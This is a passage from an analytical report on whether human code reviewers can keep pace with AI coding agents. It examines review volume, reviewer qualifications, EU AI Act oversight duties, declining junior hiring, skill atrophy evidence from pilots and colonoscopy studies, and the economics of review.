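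The timing of the studies explains less of the difference between their results, because a general trend over time would have moved review rates in the same direction. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell at the company in He and colleagues' study but rose for agents' changes in the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues sampled.

If volume is the main cause, reviews in Chen and Stratton's data should be least thorough at the firms where code grew fastest. Comparing those firms by growth rate would test this more directly than comparing studies that differ in so many other ways.

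### Detection rates and incidents

The evidence for premise 2 is incomplete because none of these studies measured how many serious faults reviewers caught before and after the volume rose. At some organisations, people review a smaller share of changes and comment on fewer of them, but nobody has shown how many more faults get through as a result. If reviewers would have found only misnamed variables in most of the reviews that no longer happen, the loss to safety could be small.

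Incident records would help show whether reviewers' behavior changed, but neither He and colleagues nor Chen and Stratton had any. According to Augment Code, Faros AI's 2026 report found that incidents per pull request tripled under high AI adoption. Pull requests also became 51% larger, so each could contain more faults. Even if the comparison between teams is fair, worse code could have caused the increase without any change in how reviewers behaved.

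If one change in a thousand caused a serious incident, the 196,212 pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied would include nearly 200 that did, probably enough to detect a doubling in the rate. But a higher incident rate wouldn't show whether the code or the reviewing had got worse. To find out, the company could give experienced engineers a random sample of changes from before and after the rush, as first submitted and without the original reviewers' comments. The engineers would have time to search each change thoroughly for serious faults. The company could then compare how many of those faults the original reviewers had caught in each period.

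## Who is qualified to review, and how new reviewers are trained

A company with too much to review can try to find more reviewers. Under Premise 3, this takes a long time because a qualified reviewer needs general skill, familiarity with the particular system, time to read, and the authority to refuse. A manager can grant authority in an afternoon and clear a reviewer's calendar within a week or two, but getting to know a large system takes months, and learning to find faults in other people's code takes years.

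### Reviewers who fall short

An engineer with twenty years' experience who joined the company last week would notice code that stores passwords unencrypted, which is a mistake in any program. But they would probably approve a change that lets support staff refund any amount, because nothing in the code mentions the company's rule that large refunds need a second signature. General skill is enough to find some serious faults. In an experiment by Braz and colleagues, developers who knew to look for security vulnerabilities often found them in code supplied by the researchers. The new engineer is therefore ready to check for common security mistakes, but not to judge whether the refund system does what the company wants.

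A maintainer with 200 changes waiting knows the system thoroughly and can reject any change, but doesn't have time to review them all properly. At fifteen minutes per change, the queue would take 50 hours to review, or 25 working days at two hours a day, and new changes keep arriving. Clearing it in one eight-hour day would leave less than two and a half minutes per change. At that pace, the maintainer isn't a qualified reviewer of most of the changes, even though they know the code well.

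Many projects depend heavily on one reviewer. According to Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026*, which covers 77,949 merged pull requests in 261 repositories, one person gives 40% of the approvals in a typical repository, and the busiest reviewers handle 47% more code than in 2022. Reviewsaur sells a review tool, so it has a reason to stress the problem. DX advises teams to choose reviewers who know the code but to avoid relying on the same few experts, which isn't possible if only a few people know the code.

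Some junior reviewers can see a fault but can't block the release. If such a reviewer notices 60% of serious faults and the team leader acts on half of the objections, the team stops only 30%. An easy remedy is to let anyone put a change on hold until a senior colleague has looked at it, though some holds will be mistaken and take up the senior colleague's time.

A project can also have too few people with the authority to approve changes. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about Chen and Stratton's paper, one junior engineer they interviewed was on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes and got to the junior's work about once a week. If others on the project had the skill and knowledge to review, the company could have relieved the shortage by letting them approve changes, without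 hiring anyone.

### How much familiarity matters

People who already knew the code did over 80% of the reviews at Chen and Stratton's firms. Woodruff concludes from this that review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the system, which a company can't simply buy. But the figure doesn't measure how good the reviews were. Teams usually send a change to the people responsible for that code, so the share would be high even if reviewers new to the code caught just as many faults.

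Bosu, Greiler and Bird came closer to measuring quality in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015). They trained a program to classify comments by whether they had been useful to the author of the change, then applied it to 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects. A larger share of reviewers' comments were useful when they had worked with the file before. The share also rose steeply during a reviewer's first year at the company and then levelled off. A year is therefore a reasonable guess at how long an experienced hire needs to learn to review well, although a comment could count as useful whether it pointed out a confusing name or a serious fault.

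*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research that links reviewers' expertise to software quality after release. This is only a correlation, and experienced reviewers may work on different code. A better test would give the same changes, with the same planted faults, to equally skilled engineers, some of whom know the system and some of whom don't.

Anthropic's Claude Code team challenges the idea that reviewers need to know the system. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, now that Claude writes roughly 90% of it. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the team's aim of spending as little human time on review as it can without increasing reverts or incidents. If that works over several years, familiarity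 matters less than premise 3 assumes. However, a reviewer doesn't need a complete model of the codebase to know the part that a change affects. Missed faults also have little effect on revert rates, as the records of He and colleagues' company showed, and serious incidents may be too rare for one team to notice a change in their rate.

Agents may also reduce a team's existing familiarity with its code. Developers know code mostly because they wrote it or reviewed it carefully, and they do less of both when agents write it and reviews become less thorough. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A team could lose reviewers who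 know its system without anyone leaving, because agents had rewritten the parts they knew.

### Why hiring adds capacity slowly

New reviewers reduce a team's review capacity before they increase it. The earlier team of 20 reviewers can check 80 changes a day, at 30 minutes each. Suppose it hires two experienced engineers who can't review alone for the first six months, and each takes an hour a day of a colleague's review time during that period. Capacity falls to 76 changes a day, then rises to 88 once the new engineers are ready. The team doesn't make up for the lost reviews until nine months after hiring them. Hiring ten people at once would cut capacity to 60 changes a day for the first six months, which an overloaded team could hardly manage.

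These figures are assumptions, and six months may be too short given how long reviewers at Microsoft kept improving. Firms can add reviewers faster by using people who already know the system but seldom review. Firms in Chen and Stratton's August data seem to have done this, since Pipeline Mag reports that the share of workers who reviewed code rose 14% after the firms adopted agents. Once all of these people are reviewing, a firm has to hire or train others.

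### What EU law asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act puts some of these qualifications into law. According to the compliance site Agent Liability EU, Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them in operation and stay aware of automation bias while doing so. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

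The article covers most of what a qualified reviewer needs. "Competence" could include both general skill and knowledge of the particular system. The article doesn't mention time, although "support" could reasonably include it.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, assessing credit, identifying people remotely by their biometrics, and controlling safety in transport. Software development isn't on the list. The Act would therefore require a competent overseer for an agent that ranks job applicants, but not for one that submits changes to an ordinary web shop.

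The duties also do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the rules in July 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The same regulation weakened a separate duty on organisations to ensure that their staff understand AI. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding, but the competence requirement in Article 26 is unchanged.

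Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people can't reliably perform the oversight the policies require, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. Such a policy can make a flawed system look safe and shift the blame for its errors to the person overseeing it. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the system. In the flight simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students with a computer's help missed problems that others caught, which supports his concern.

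The Act requires overseers to be competent and to have the power to intervene, and it requires systems to be designed so that they can. These requirements are a good answer to the charge that the law ignores human limits, but they don't meet Green's demand for evidence. Training people about automation bias doesn't guarantee that they will resist it, and Article 26 sets no detection rate that an overseer must reach. Technical standards might add one. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management. In the meantime, a deployer could plant known errors and measure how many its overseers catch.

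Even a well-enforced rule only raises demand for qualified overseers. Somebody still has to train them.

### The missing junior loop

Most reviewers learned by doing simpler work first. A junior developer, for example, takes on small tasks, gets corrections from a colleague, fixes the resulting bugs and learns which parts of the system break easily. After some years, the developer starts reviewing other people's changes. Companies rarely paid for this training separately, because they needed the routine code anyway.

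Catalini and colleagues call the break in this path the "missing junior loop". In their economic model, people build up expertise through routine work, so automating entry-level work saves money now but later leaves fewer people able to verify what machines produce. Each step is plausible, but the conclusion depends on whether companies really hire fewer juniors, whether reviewers need to have done routine work themselves, and whether human reviewers will still be needed by the time today's juniors would have qualified.

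Juniors who keep their jobs can also miss out on training. If an agent writes the code and the junior passes a reviewer's comments straight back to it, the junior learns little from either the writing or the correction. Most respondents to Newman and colleagues' survey already felt that reviewing offered less chance to mentor authors. Similarly, in Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, some reviewers said their approach to mentoring changed when they couldn't see a person taking responsibility for an AI-written change.

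Open-source projects train future maintainers by accepting small contributions from strangers, and this kind of training may be declining too. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories in which the merge rate for one-time contributors' changes was 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. Some of the rejected changes were probably careless AI output that taught nobody anything. Few casual contributors become maintainers anyway. In another study that Rahman and colleagues cite, casual contributors made up 49% of contributors to popular projects but wrote under 2% of the commits. The lower merge rate would matter most if projects turned away the few newcomers who would have stayed.

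### Whether AI has reduced entry-level hiring

Trends in junior software hiring are hard to interpret because several things happened at once. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, central banks raised interest rates sharply in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared that November. Junior hiring also rises and falls with the economy more than senior hiring does, so the effect of a downturn on beginners can look like an effect of AI.

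Three studies from 2025 illustrate the disagreement. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, used US payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. It compared workers within the same firm, which controls for shocks that hit a whole firm equally but not for those that hit junior programmers hardest. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, by Hosseini and Lichtinger, found that junior employment fell at US firms that adopted AI relative to those that didn't, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors. But *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Humlum and Vestergaard, found almost no effect on earnings or hours in Danish records. The findings could all be right, since the effects on Danish workers in many occupations may differ from those on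 junior programmers in America.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found a better way to separate the effects of AI from those of the economy. They studied 5,425 large firms that already used GitHub Enterprise, a platform for managing code. The firms' contracts had set the dates of their next reviews before GitHub launched Copilot for businesses in January 2023. Each contract review after the launch gave GitHub a chance to sell Copilot, so firms with earlier review dates tended to adopt it earlier. Reaching the review date raised adoption by 19 percentage points within a year.

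Interest rates differed between the firms' home countries in the Americas and Europe, but there is no obvious reason why a firm with a March review date should have faced higher rates, or over-hired more, than one with a September date. So differences in hiring after the reviews are fairly good evidence of Copilot's effect, as long as the reviews didn't change hiring in some other way, such as through other software that GitHub sold at the same time.

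The estimates apply to firms that adopted Copilot when they did because of their review date.

| Outcome after about a year | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All technical hiring | −36% | −3% to −65% |
| Software engineering hiring | −35% | −0.4% to −67% |
| Junior software engineering hiring | −45% | −1% to −85% |
| Junior hiring in systems and infrastructure | No detectable change | |
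| Departures of technical staff | No detectable change | |

Junior hiring held steady in systems and infrastructure, where people write less code, which suggests that firms weren't cutting back on beginners in general. Hiring of accountants and financial analysts, whose work generative AI affects but Copilot doesn't, also held steady. Without the contract dates, Copilot would have seemed to increase software headcount, which was 1.8% higher after firms adopted it because those firms had already been growing.

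The ranges are very wide, though. The junior estimate is consistent with anything from almost no fall to the near-disappearance of these jobs. The test behind it, which compares junior with senior hiring at the same firm, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Raymond and Dillon also describe early effects, from 2023 and 2024, when Copilot mostly suggested code and answered questions. Current agents do far more of a junior's work. They could reduce hiring further, or make software so much cheaper that companies start more projects and need more people.

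This result is compatible with Chen and Stratton's August 2026 paper, in which firms that adopted agents showed no significant change in employment. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff or 13.8% in engineers, but a sharp drop in hiring takes time to shrink a workforce. Firms in Raymond and Dillon's sample hired about 2.5% of their total staff each month. If technical hiring ran at the same rate, cutting it by 36% for a year would leave around 10% fewer technical staff than otherwise, a fall too small for Chen and Stratton's estimate for engineers to rule out. Raymond and Dillon also found no detectable fall in technical headcount after a year.

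Early AI tools probably reduced junior software hiring at some large firms, though nobody knows precisely by how much. The evidence doesn't show that fewer people are entering the profession, because people the large firms didn't hire may have found jobs at smaller ones. Smaller firms can also train future reviewers if they give them enough of the work to learn from.

### A pool that shrinks after a delay

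A cut in training has little effect at first, and this makes it easy to overlook. Suppose a profession has 100 qualified reviewers. Each year 8% of them retire or move to other work, and eight newly trained people replace them. Training takes five years. If companies then take on four trainees a year instead of eight, nothing changes for five years, because people who had already started keep finishing. After that,

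reviewers next year = 0.92 × reviewers this year + 4.

| Years after the cut | Qualified reviewers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 100 |
| 10 | 83 |
| 15 | 72 |
| 20 | 64 |
| 30 | 56 |
| Long run | 50 |

The pool stops shrinking at 50, where an 8% loss is four people a year and the four new reviewers replace them exactly.

Recovery is just as slow. If companies noticed the shortage after fifteen years and went back to eight trainees, the pool would still fall from 72 to 64 over the next five years. It would then take more than eight years to regain half of the 36 missing reviewers.

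The example holds the loss rate constant, but higher pay might persuade reviewers to stay. If only 5% left each year, an intake of four would support 80 reviewers in the long run. The loss rate could also rise if people who stop writing code lose the ability to review it. A single company can avoid the decline by hiring reviewers from its competitors, though this doesn't increase the total number of reviewers.

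If better tools let each reviewer check twice as much work to the same standard, 50 reviewers could do the work of 100, so a smaller pool wouldn't necessarily mean a shortage. But agents have been increasing the amount of work to check, and companies deciding how many juniors to hire this year would have to guess how many reviewers they will need in the 2030s.

### Whether practice could replace the junior years

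Catalini and colleagues propose "synthetic practice", in which people learn from AI-generated exercises instead of years of routine work, and expect it to help them master the work sooner. A trainee might review simulated changes with planted faults, or past changes at the company that caused outages, and find out immediately what they had missed.

The main advantage of practice changes is that trainees would see many more faults. A junior reviewer who checks ten changes a day, 2% of them with a serious fault, sees about 50 such faults in a working year and may never hear about the ones they miss. If half of the practice changes contained a serious fault, the same reviewer would see 50 in two weeks and get feedback on each. Airport screeners already get similar practice from fictitious weapons added to their X-ray images.

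In the stock example, cutting training from five years to two and a half would also double the long-run number of reviewers, from 50 to 100, if companies kept the same number of training places. Four trainees a year for five years fill 20 places. With training half as long, those 20 places would produce eight reviewers a year, enough to sustain the original 100. If only four people still started each year, they would join the pool sooner, but its long-run size would stay at 50.

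Exercises seem best suited to teaching general skill. They could also teach some familiarity with the company if they used its code and past failures, but a trainee would still need to learn why colleagues made particular decisions and what customers rely on. Heavy practice on exercises where faults are frequent might also lead trainees to expect too many faults in real work, where they are rare. Trainers could reduce that problem by making faults less frequent towards the end of the course, though this would slow practice.

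Catalini and colleagues support the idea with an economic model but have not tested it in a trial. A company could run one by giving half its new developers a year of ordinary junior work and the other half a year of work mixed with exercises. Both groups would then review the same changes from the company's own system, with faults planted at a realistic rate. If the second group caught as many faults as developers with several years' experience, the missing junior loop would threaten the supply of reviewers much less.

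## Whether people who stop writing code lose the ability to review it

Even if companies train enough new reviewers, experienced ones may get worse at reviewing. Most of them learned by writing code, and many now write very little. At the company that He and colleagues followed, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing before the productivity target to about 90% by April 2026. Its engineers could use the time they save to review code, but this adds qualified reviewers only if people stay good at judging code they no longer write.

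*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in automated factories and aircraft. A control system ran the plant in normal conditions, while a human operator watched and took over when something went wrong. Manual skills fade without use, so a once-skilled operator might perform like a beginner when taking over. Failures also call for unusual actions, which take more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge added that people recall knowledge best when they use it often, and build up knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. Plants of the time could rely on operators who had learned to run them by hand, but later generations of operators would not have that experience.

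A code reviewer is in an easier position than an operator who has minutes to prevent an accident. A reviewer who is out of practice can look up a function, run the code or ask a colleague, so lost fluency may slow the review more than it reduces accuracy. But a reviewer with 200 changes waiting doesn't have time for these checks.

### Three different losses

Skill atrophy is the loss of an ability a person once had. To show it, researchers have to test people before and after they stop practising, or compare people who stopped with similar people who continued.

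A beginner who hands work to an agent from the start may never learn to review code. The best evidence for this comes from experiments that randomly assign learners to work with or without AI and test them afterwards.

A developer can also stay as skilled as ever but no longer understand a particular system after agents rewrite it. The only way to detect this is to ask the developer questions about that system's code.

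Writers often use evidence about learning new skills to argue that people lose skills they already have. *Agents That Teach* (2026), which proposes coding agents that help their users keep learning, defines skill atrophy as the gradual decline of abilities that people don't practise. But its evidence includes an experiment in which developers learned a programming library they had never used, so they had no existing skill with it that could decline.

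### What happens to skills that experts stop using

Airline pilots have spent decades supervising machines that do much of their former work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Their ability to steer by hand and scan the instruments was largely intact, although only two of them ever practised flying with both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to steer turned off.

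The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. All 16 had trained in an older method of navigation in which the pilot must keep track of the aircraft's position, and none still practised it. When they had to use it, only one completed the flight without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must land or abandon the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

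In the part of the experiment most like code review, the researchers also gave the pilots faulty instruments and secretly disabled the system that warns of such failures. In 47 of 48 cases the pilot remarked that something was wrong. But when the altimeter failed, five pilots noticed the problem and didn't check the reading against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. A reviewer who has stopped writing code might likewise sense that a change looks odd and approve it anyway.

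Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group of pilots who still flew without automation, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. Their interpretation is supported by a 1971 experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months after training. Their control skills held up well, but their memory for procedures declined significantly. Among the 747 pilots Casner and colleagues tested, those whose thoughts wandered more often also made more navigation errors. Paying close attention to the automation may therefore preserve skill, though easily distracted pilots might have navigated worse anyway.

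### The colonoscopy studies

Medicine offers a more direct comparison of people before and after they began using AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they performed without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

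The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or an ordinary fluctuation between seasons could explain some of the fall. Once the centres had AI, they also had to perform some procedures with it and others without. If patients who were more likely to have adenomas tended to get the AI, the remaining patients would have had fewer for the doctors to find. The fall persisted after statistical adjustment, but the adjustment could only account for recorded differences.

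Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have changed how they searched, because they were used to a machine pointing things out. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues that offers some support for this, since participants' eyes travelled less far when they had the AI's help.

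Pedersen and colleagues ran a larger trial in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

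Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when their unassisted performance fell, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

This explanation is reasonable, but the Norwegian trial isn't a close replication. AI never improved the experienced doctors' detection rate, so they may hardly have relied on it. The results also don't rule out a moderate decline, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp runs from 24% lower to 12% higher. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which unassisted detection did not decline, but the doctors' growing experience could have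 hidden a loss of skill.

These studies suggest that people search less carefully while a machine is helping them. The studies are weaker evidence that experts permanently lose the skill.

Nobody has tested how many faults experienced developers can find, then retested them several years later, after agents had taken over their coding. The closest evidence is a survey of developers' own habits, reported in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026). Developers said that when they program with AI, they less often step through code with a debugger, read documentation or review pull requests, but find and fix bugs about as often as without it. If they are right, they still practise one of the skills that reviewers need most, though they may now do it by describing the bug to an agent.

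### Skills that learners never acquire

The evidence about learning is stronger. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic trial in which 52 regular Python programmers worked on two tasks with Trio, a library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use an AI chat assistant that was able to write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower (0.74 standard deviations) and was not significantly faster on the tasks.

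The gap was widest on questions about debugging and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but their explanation is plausible. People without AI ran into more errors and had to work out the causes themselves. Reviewers need both abilities because they have to follow what the code does and recognise why it will fail.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had one.

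| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
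| Repeatedly had it check and fix code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach. Someone who asks for an explanation may simply be keener to learn.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people who delegate a task learn less from it. But he points out that the trial used GPT-4o, an old model even then, and, more importantly, that a developer who learns less from each task might complete more tasks. If people learned 75% as much per task, they would have to do a third more tasks to learn the same amount overall. Goedecke doubts that anything fully replaces working through a codebase by hand, but the trial was too short to test this, at about an hour.

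The trial also tested people with the older kind of assistant, which answers questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because users don't have to think about how to phrase each question. The effect on future reviewers could be larger than the trial suggests, especially with fewer junior jobs where people can learn in other ways.

### Losing track of a codebase

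In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey (2026) uses the term cognitive debt to mean the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its system. Storey taught a course in which student teams built products quickly with AI. By week eight, one team was stuck because simple changes kept breaking other parts of its product. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together.

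No developer has to understand a whole system, as long as someone on the team understands each part. The danger is that a team loses the last person who understands a part without noticing. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and discussions by practitioners, and found that cognitive debt can build up unnoticed while the code works and passes its tests, until developers have to change or explain the code. These accounts describe the problem well but can't show how common it is.

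In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) describe an experiment very close to code review. They had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short piece of Java by hand and another with a language model. The researchers then planted faults in both, such as a reversed condition or a number that was off by one, and asked participants to find them. On average, participants found 11% more faults in the code they had written by hand and finished 20% faster.

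The difference is modest, but the programs were only one method long and the test came in the same session. The gap could be wider in a large system or after a few months, because there would be more to understand. It could also be narrower, since authors forget their own code too. Participants who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well.

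Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, found a larger effect with an agent. They asked 54 computer science students to build a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited the code, while others had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The agent's users built more accurate games but did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone had to add features without the agent, its users did only slightly better, despite starting with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse.

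These results probably overstate the problem for reviewers. The students answered most of the questions from memory, whereas a reviewer has the code on the screen. The agent's users did worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was the type most like code review, in which students saw a piece of their code and had to say what would happen if it changed.

How people use AI also matters, as it did in the Trio trial. Tavantzis and colleagues cite an experiment by Alakmeh and others as evidence that people can finish a task with AI and still be unable to explain it. Oertel and colleagues point out that this experiment, with 21 participants, found no major difference in understanding between working with AI and without it. The participants who struggled had let the AI lead.

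Oertel's and Balepur's experiments both tested authors, but reviewers mostly read code that somebody else wrote, so they never had an author's knowledge of the change they are reviewing. They learned about the surrounding system by writing code, including which other parts depend on a function and what went wrong the last time someone altered it.

### Whether reviewing depends on writing

None of this evidence shows that people must write code to stay good at reviewing it. People in several other professions judge things they don't produce themselves. Patent examiners don't have to invent, and radiologists learn to recognise breast cancer by looking at mammograms. However, a radiologist can learn from a biopsy whether a suspicion was right, while code reviewers seldom find out what they missed.

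Some details of the Trio trial suggest that writing code matters because of the thinking it requires. About half of the people with the assistant retyped its code by hand, and Goedecke notes that their quiz scores were as low as those of people who pasted it. The five participants who had the assistant write code and asked it for explanations scored well. Five people are too few to prove much, but their scores are consistent with the idea that reading can teach as much as writing if the reader works to understand the code.

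Writing code forces that effort more reliably than reading it does. A developer who misunderstands a function will usually write code that fails, and then have to find out why. A reviewer with the same misunderstanding can approve the change and never learn of the mistake. Many reviews also involve little effort, since a silent approval may take only a few seconds. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 50% of respondents said that code review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, while 28% disagreed.

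Previous skill still helps people understand code that an agent writes. Balepur and colleagues tested the students on web programming before the task. Among those who used the agent, novices produced games as accurate as the experts' but understood them less well. So a developer who learned to code before agents arrived probably has an advantage as a reviewer, but how long that advantage lasts without practice is unknown.

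A company could test whether developers who stop writing code get worse at reviewing it by randomly assigning experienced developers to three groups for a year. One group would write some code by hand, another would only review, and the third would only review but would regularly see the faults it had missed. All three would then look for planted faults in the same unfamiliar changes. If developers who still wrote code caught 75% of the faults and those who only reviewed caught 65%, each group would need to face roughly 330 faults for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That could mean 33 developers per group with ten faults each, or somewhat more developers because reviewers vary in skill. If the group that received feedback did as well as the one that wrote code, reviewers who get such feedback could stop writing code without getting worse at review.

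### Whether higher-level skills make up for the loss

Some developers expect to become better reviewers as agents take over the details. One person Newman and colleagues interviewed said that automating low-level review "enables for much richer higher-level review". In the survey, 56% of respondents said they now put more effort into checking that a change solves the right problem, and 15% disagreed. Developers may well get better at this as they spend more time on it. Programmers have also lost low-level skills before without much harm. For example, few today can write the machine instructions that their programs turn into.

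But the survey doesn't measure how well reviewers judge what they pay attention to. Respondents to *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* felt they had less control over design and architecture when they worked with AI. They also said they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do, and neither answer suggests that they understood their systems better.

Designers of cockpit automation hoped that pilots would use the time it saved to follow the progress of the flight. Casner and colleagues found that when pilots had to follow the flight's progress themselves, it was among the things they did worst. Some had let their minds wander instead of using the extra time as the designers intended. Reviewers may have the same difficulty, particularly if their employers fill the time that agents save with more changes to approve.

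Design and detail are also hard to separate in code. A reviewer may have to notice that one line reads an old copy of a customer's balance before recognising that the whole payment design is unsafe. A reviewer who no longer notices such details would miss the design fault too.

### Remedies

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that was unrealistic, to have them practice on a simulator. The equivalent for developers would be writing some changes without an agent. Doing this one afternoon a week would take about a tenth of their working time. Goedecke suggests that engineers may eventually have to spend a fifth of their time studying their codebases, much as doctors attend courses to keep their knowledge current.

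The pilots' results show that what people practise matters. Eleven of the 16 sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp but left on the display that showed them how to steer. Casner and colleagues thought this probably wasn't enough to maintain their instrument scanning. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instruments in training handled the failures no better than the others, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures. A developer who writes only routine functions by hand might similarly keep a skill that agents have made unimportant. Practice at diagnosing unfamiliar bugs would be closer to what reviewers need.

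Some indirect evidence supports requiring people to explain an AI-written change before they can merge it. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes an experiment by Sankaranarayanan that compared people who used AI without restrictions with people who used it with structured support. Both groups built software equally fast, but when they later had to maintain it without AI, 77% of the unrestricted users failed, compared with 39% of those who had received support. The experiment did not measure their ability to find faults in other people's code.

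Practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues propose similar checks, which they call comprehension gates, and recommend keeping changes small enough to review. A gate is easy to cheat, because an author can ask an agent for the explanation as well as the code. Storey warns against generated explanations because they can make a team appear to understand a system that nobody has thought about. A reviewer could instead ask the author a few questions in person, but this would take more of the reviewer's time.

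Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee agents, training them to recognise their own fatigue and setting up routines that preserve their expertise. The proposals draw on earlier research into automation, and the paper doesn't test them on teams that use coding agents. Rotation could help some kinds of knowledge and harm others. Moving a developer between writing and reviewing the same system would keep both skills in use. Moving developers between systems would spread knowledge more widely, but for some months after each move they would be reviewing code they didn't know well.

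Storey suggests rebuilding knowledge of a particular system through walkthroughs in which developers explain code they did not write. *Cognitive Tours* (2026), a later paper by Storey, presents a prototype tool for this purpose. A tour leads the reader from a user's need through the design decisions to the code and its tests. AI can suggest stops and flag outdated ones, but people choose what to include and write the explanation, because Storey expects them to learn mainly from that work. A team could test whether tours help reviewers by planting faults in two comparable parts of its system, one with a tour and one without, and comparing how many faults reviewers find in each.

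## What review costs and who pays for it

It costs money to train reviewers, keep them in practice and give them time to read. A firm has a financial reason to pay for this only if review prevents losses to the firm itself that are larger than the cost of review.

### When a review pays for itself

For a single change, a review pays when

fault probability × detection rate × loss avoided > wage × time.

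Suppose a half-hour review costs $50, at $100 an hour for the reviewer. An undetected fault costs the firm $5,000 on average, and reviewers catch 60% of faults. If 5% of changes have a fault, the average review saves $150, three times what it costs. If agents improve and only 1% of changes have a fault, the average review saves $30, and the firm loses $20 on each one. Review breaks even when about 1.7% of changes are faulty. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rarer, which is known as the prevalence effect. If they catch only 40% at the 1% fault rate, the average review saves $20 instead of $30.

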